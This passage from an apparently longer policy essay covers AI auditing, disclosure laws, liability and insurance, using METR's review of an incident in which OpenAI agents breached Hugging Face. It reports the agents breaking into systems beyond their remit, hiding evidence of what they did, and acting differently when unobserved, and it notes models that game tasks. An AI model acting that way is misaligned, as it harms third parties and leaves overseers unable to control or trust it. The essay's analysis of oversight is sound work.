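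METR's review of the Hugging Face breach shows that an auditor's dependence on the company it reviews matters even when the company doesn't pay it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says METR was not paid. OpenAI set the terms, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, the only place where they could read the agents' logs. OpenAI limited their review to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, although the incident lasted two months.

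The researchers did not understand how the agents had organised themselves until their last day there. OpenAI had shared more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so the researchers used AI to help read them, and found that the AI often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning too readily. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that supplied one of the three researchers, thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems was probably more important than what the team had studied.

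The public still learned a lot from the review, including that the agents had tried to cover up evidence of their actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Voluntary access had produced useful results before. In May, METR used internal models and private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

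A developer that can invite an evaluator can also decide not to invite it back, a choice Gujarat's factories did not have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks independent researchers should lead the investigation of a serious incident or review it in depth, and should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

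### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the review. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and was given no further details. According to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), Balesni was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking any of the company's intellectual property.

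OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement, it said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what their letter described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It added that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors (reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

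Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company may legitimately protect its secrets, and its rules still apply when evaluators visit. But if employees can't tell which conversations might get them fired, they will probably say less to evaluators, whatever OpenAI intended. A written agreement on what staff may share, made before the evaluators arrive, would reduce this problem.

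California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers. The protection mainly covers reports to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act, not reports to a nonprofit evaluator.

### What evaluators say they cannot establish

Even an evaluator with unlimited access would face technical limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex, because groups of agents have many more sources of variation than a single model. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

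Evaluators have no simple way to tell when they have tested enough, according to Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators. He still considers evaluations among the best evidence available. Their findings can be informative about specific worries. For example, Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not doing it to pursue some very long-term goal.

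Evaluators may also have to trust that they are testing the right model. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage mentions the risk that a developer deceptively chooses which model to show its auditors, and suggests rewarding whistleblowers who expose false claims. Brundage also says that auditors have an advantage over published reports because they could confirm a claim without releasing the confidential evidence behind it.

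### What three state laws reveal

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some disclosure. The Paypers, a news site, summarised the three laws in November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the audits in the Illinois law when the governor signed it in July.

| Law | In force from | What large developers must reveal | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety frameworks | The public |
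| | | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | The state |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks | The public |
| | | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | The state |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Broadly similar information | The public and the state |
| | 2028 | Evidence for a yearly independent audit | The auditor |

Only California's law has had time to affect anyone, and it has been in force for less than a year. The effects of the other two laws can still only be forecast. The clearest change so far is that developers published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these give little evidence of how much effort developers put into testing.

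The safety indexes had to assume that companies were telling the truth, and SB 53 may help with that problem. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks and lets the state penalise a developer that breaks its own framework. But the developer writes that framework, so the law also gives developers a reason to promise less. They were already promising less for competitive reasons, as Anthropic showed when it abandoned its commitment to pause.

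The incident reports will mostly inform officials, as restaurant inspections in Los Angeles did before restaurants displayed grade cards. However, officials who receive reports from every developer can notice patterns that no customer could, and they can act on harm to people who aren't customers.

Some serious incidents may fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes. The Hugging Face breach caused none of these. The definition also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the breach met that condition.

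The fines are small for the largest companies. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which OpenAI earned about every 13 minutes in the third quarter. A public finding that OpenAI broke the law could cost it more by alarming customers or investors.

### What liability can and cannot reach

Liability worked very well in the laboratory, where software enforced it perfectly. In practice, a developer may be unable to pay damages, or victims may be unable to prove who harmed them.

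The economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses how liability is limited by a company's assets. Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion and a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $300 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent 0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million of expected harm a year, which is more than it costs. But because the developer can lose only its $10 billion, the safeguard reduces its own expected losses by just $50 million a year, so it doesn't buy it. The developer would need at least $60 billion in assets for the safeguard to pay for itself.

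A very large developer might be able to pay for one accident of this size. Anthropic, for example, had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026. A small company that released an equally dangerous open-weight model could not pay, so liability restrains it much less.

When harm is hard to trace, rich and poor developers alike have less incentive to adopt safeguards. If courts can link only one accident in five to the developer responsible, the safeguard saves even a very rich developer $100 million instead of $500 million. Courts could compensate by awarding five times the harm when they identify the developer, but damages would then reach $500 billion, which could again exceed the developer's assets.

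Who is liable also matters. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an expert, such as a doctor, who relies on an AI system that sometimes generates false information. The developer can invest in reliability, but the doctor can't see how much it has invested. If only the doctor is liable to an injured patient, the developer invests nothing, because it can't charge more for reliability the doctor can't see.

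Liability gives the developer a reason to invest in reliability. In the model, an unreliable answer is no better than a coin toss, so when the AI gives one about a dangerous treatment, it approves the treatment half the time. If a fraction *q* of treatments are dangerous and each of those does harm *H*, raising reliability by one percentage point prevents expected harm of 0.01 × *qH*/2 per patient. With *q* at 0.4 and *H* at $100,000, that is $200 per patient, which is the most the developer will pay for the improvement. If the doctor checks the answers and catches 60% of the unreliable ones, the improvement saves the developer only $80 per patient, so better checking by users can lead to a less reliable AI.

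If developers are liable, doctors may check less carefully because they can pass the blame to the developer. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that users should be liable only when getting them to check is essential, and that their checking becomes less important as the technology improves. They also consider a compromise in which the developer pays only if the user has checked, but a court would then need evidence that the user did so.

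In Tsoy's model, by contrast, moving existing liability from the firms that use an AI model to its developer changed nobody's investment, because those firms know how much safety training the developer has done and can pay for it. When they can't see how much it has done, who is liable affects investment.

Liability law for AI is still unsettled. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software and AI systems as products, so victims need not prove that the producer was careless. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. The EU withdrew a broader proposal on AI liability. In the United States, it is unclear whether a law that shields websites from liability for other people's content also protects AI developers.

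### Whether insurers can price the risk

An insurer could act as an inspector with its own money at stake. If it charged a careless developer $100 million a year and a careful one $50 million, developers would have a financial reason to do testing that customers never see. Tomei and colleagues point to commercial property, where higher premiums led owners to install new roofs and make other improvements. They also argue that cyber insurance has encouraged companies to adopt better security.

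But those owners had their own buildings to protect. An insurer charges a developer for harm to strangers only if the strangers could successfully claim against the developer, so insurance has the same gaps as liability law. It is also limited by the developer's assets. A developer with $10 billion has little reason to buy $100 billion of cover, since most of the extra money would go to victims it could never have paid. A law could require the extra cover, as many countries require drivers to insure against injuring others, but an insurer would still have to be willing to sell it.

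AI risks are hard to insure partly because so many companies depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of an AI failure costing $1 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year and will get more than 20 in fewer than one year out of 500. If all the companies use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss in a single year.

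Tomei and colleagues add that insurers cannot predict how often AI models will fail or what courts will award, because the models are opaque and the law on AI harm is uncertain. They suggest that bonds could spread the cost of a disaster among investors, who would lose their money if it happened. But the terms that trigger such a bond may not match the real losses, a problem the 2024 CrowdStrike software failure exposed.

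Some insurers have responded by moving to exclude AI from their coverage. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company's ordinary liability policy may therefore not cover its chatbot's mistakes.

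Others, such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sell cover designed for AI. AIUC combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard called AIUC-1. Desai reports that it now offers certification together with conventional security audits, and that it retests agents every quarter. Frequent retests suit products that change often, and an insurer that pays claims has a reason to want them done honestly. But companies mostly buy such cover for the agents they use or sell, so it gives more evidence about failures that hurt customers than about how well a developer contains unreleased models.

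Developers sometimes take on the risk themselves. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up sales, and Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues argue that such a promise can commit a company to investing more in avoiding infringement. Copyright probably came early because publishers and artists can recognise their own work and afford lawyers, whereas victims of AI-assisted fraud usually can't identify the model.

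### Cost, entry and false assurance

A common objection is that audits cost money and delay releases. Evaluators often need 20 working days, or four weeks, which is a long time for a company that releases models continuously. NPR says they often receive a finished model with only 10 to 14 days' notice before its release. Much of the delay is avoidable if evaluators start during training, as embedded evaluators could.

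Compliance can also protect large companies from new competitors, because a fixed cost is harder for a small developer to bear. To limit this, New York's law applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, yet its GLM-5.2 model never refused when American government testers had it turn software flaws into attacks. A threshold based on what a model can do would catch more of the dangerous cases, but someone would first have to test the model to know whether the threshold applied.

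The most serious objection to audits is that a bad one can do more harm than none. Buyers who trust it may stop checking, and careless developers may gain more from a certificate than careful developers do, as careless websites did from paid trust seals. Desai suggests that auditors should disclose their commercial relationships and state which safeguards they did and did not examine. These disclosures would help a bank's specialists more than a shop owner choosing a chatbot, who will probably notice only that the product passed.

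Disclosing conflicts of interest is also less effective than removing them. Gujarat's regulator knew that factories paid their own auditors, so it stopped taking the audits seriously. The reports became useful again only after the researchers changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.
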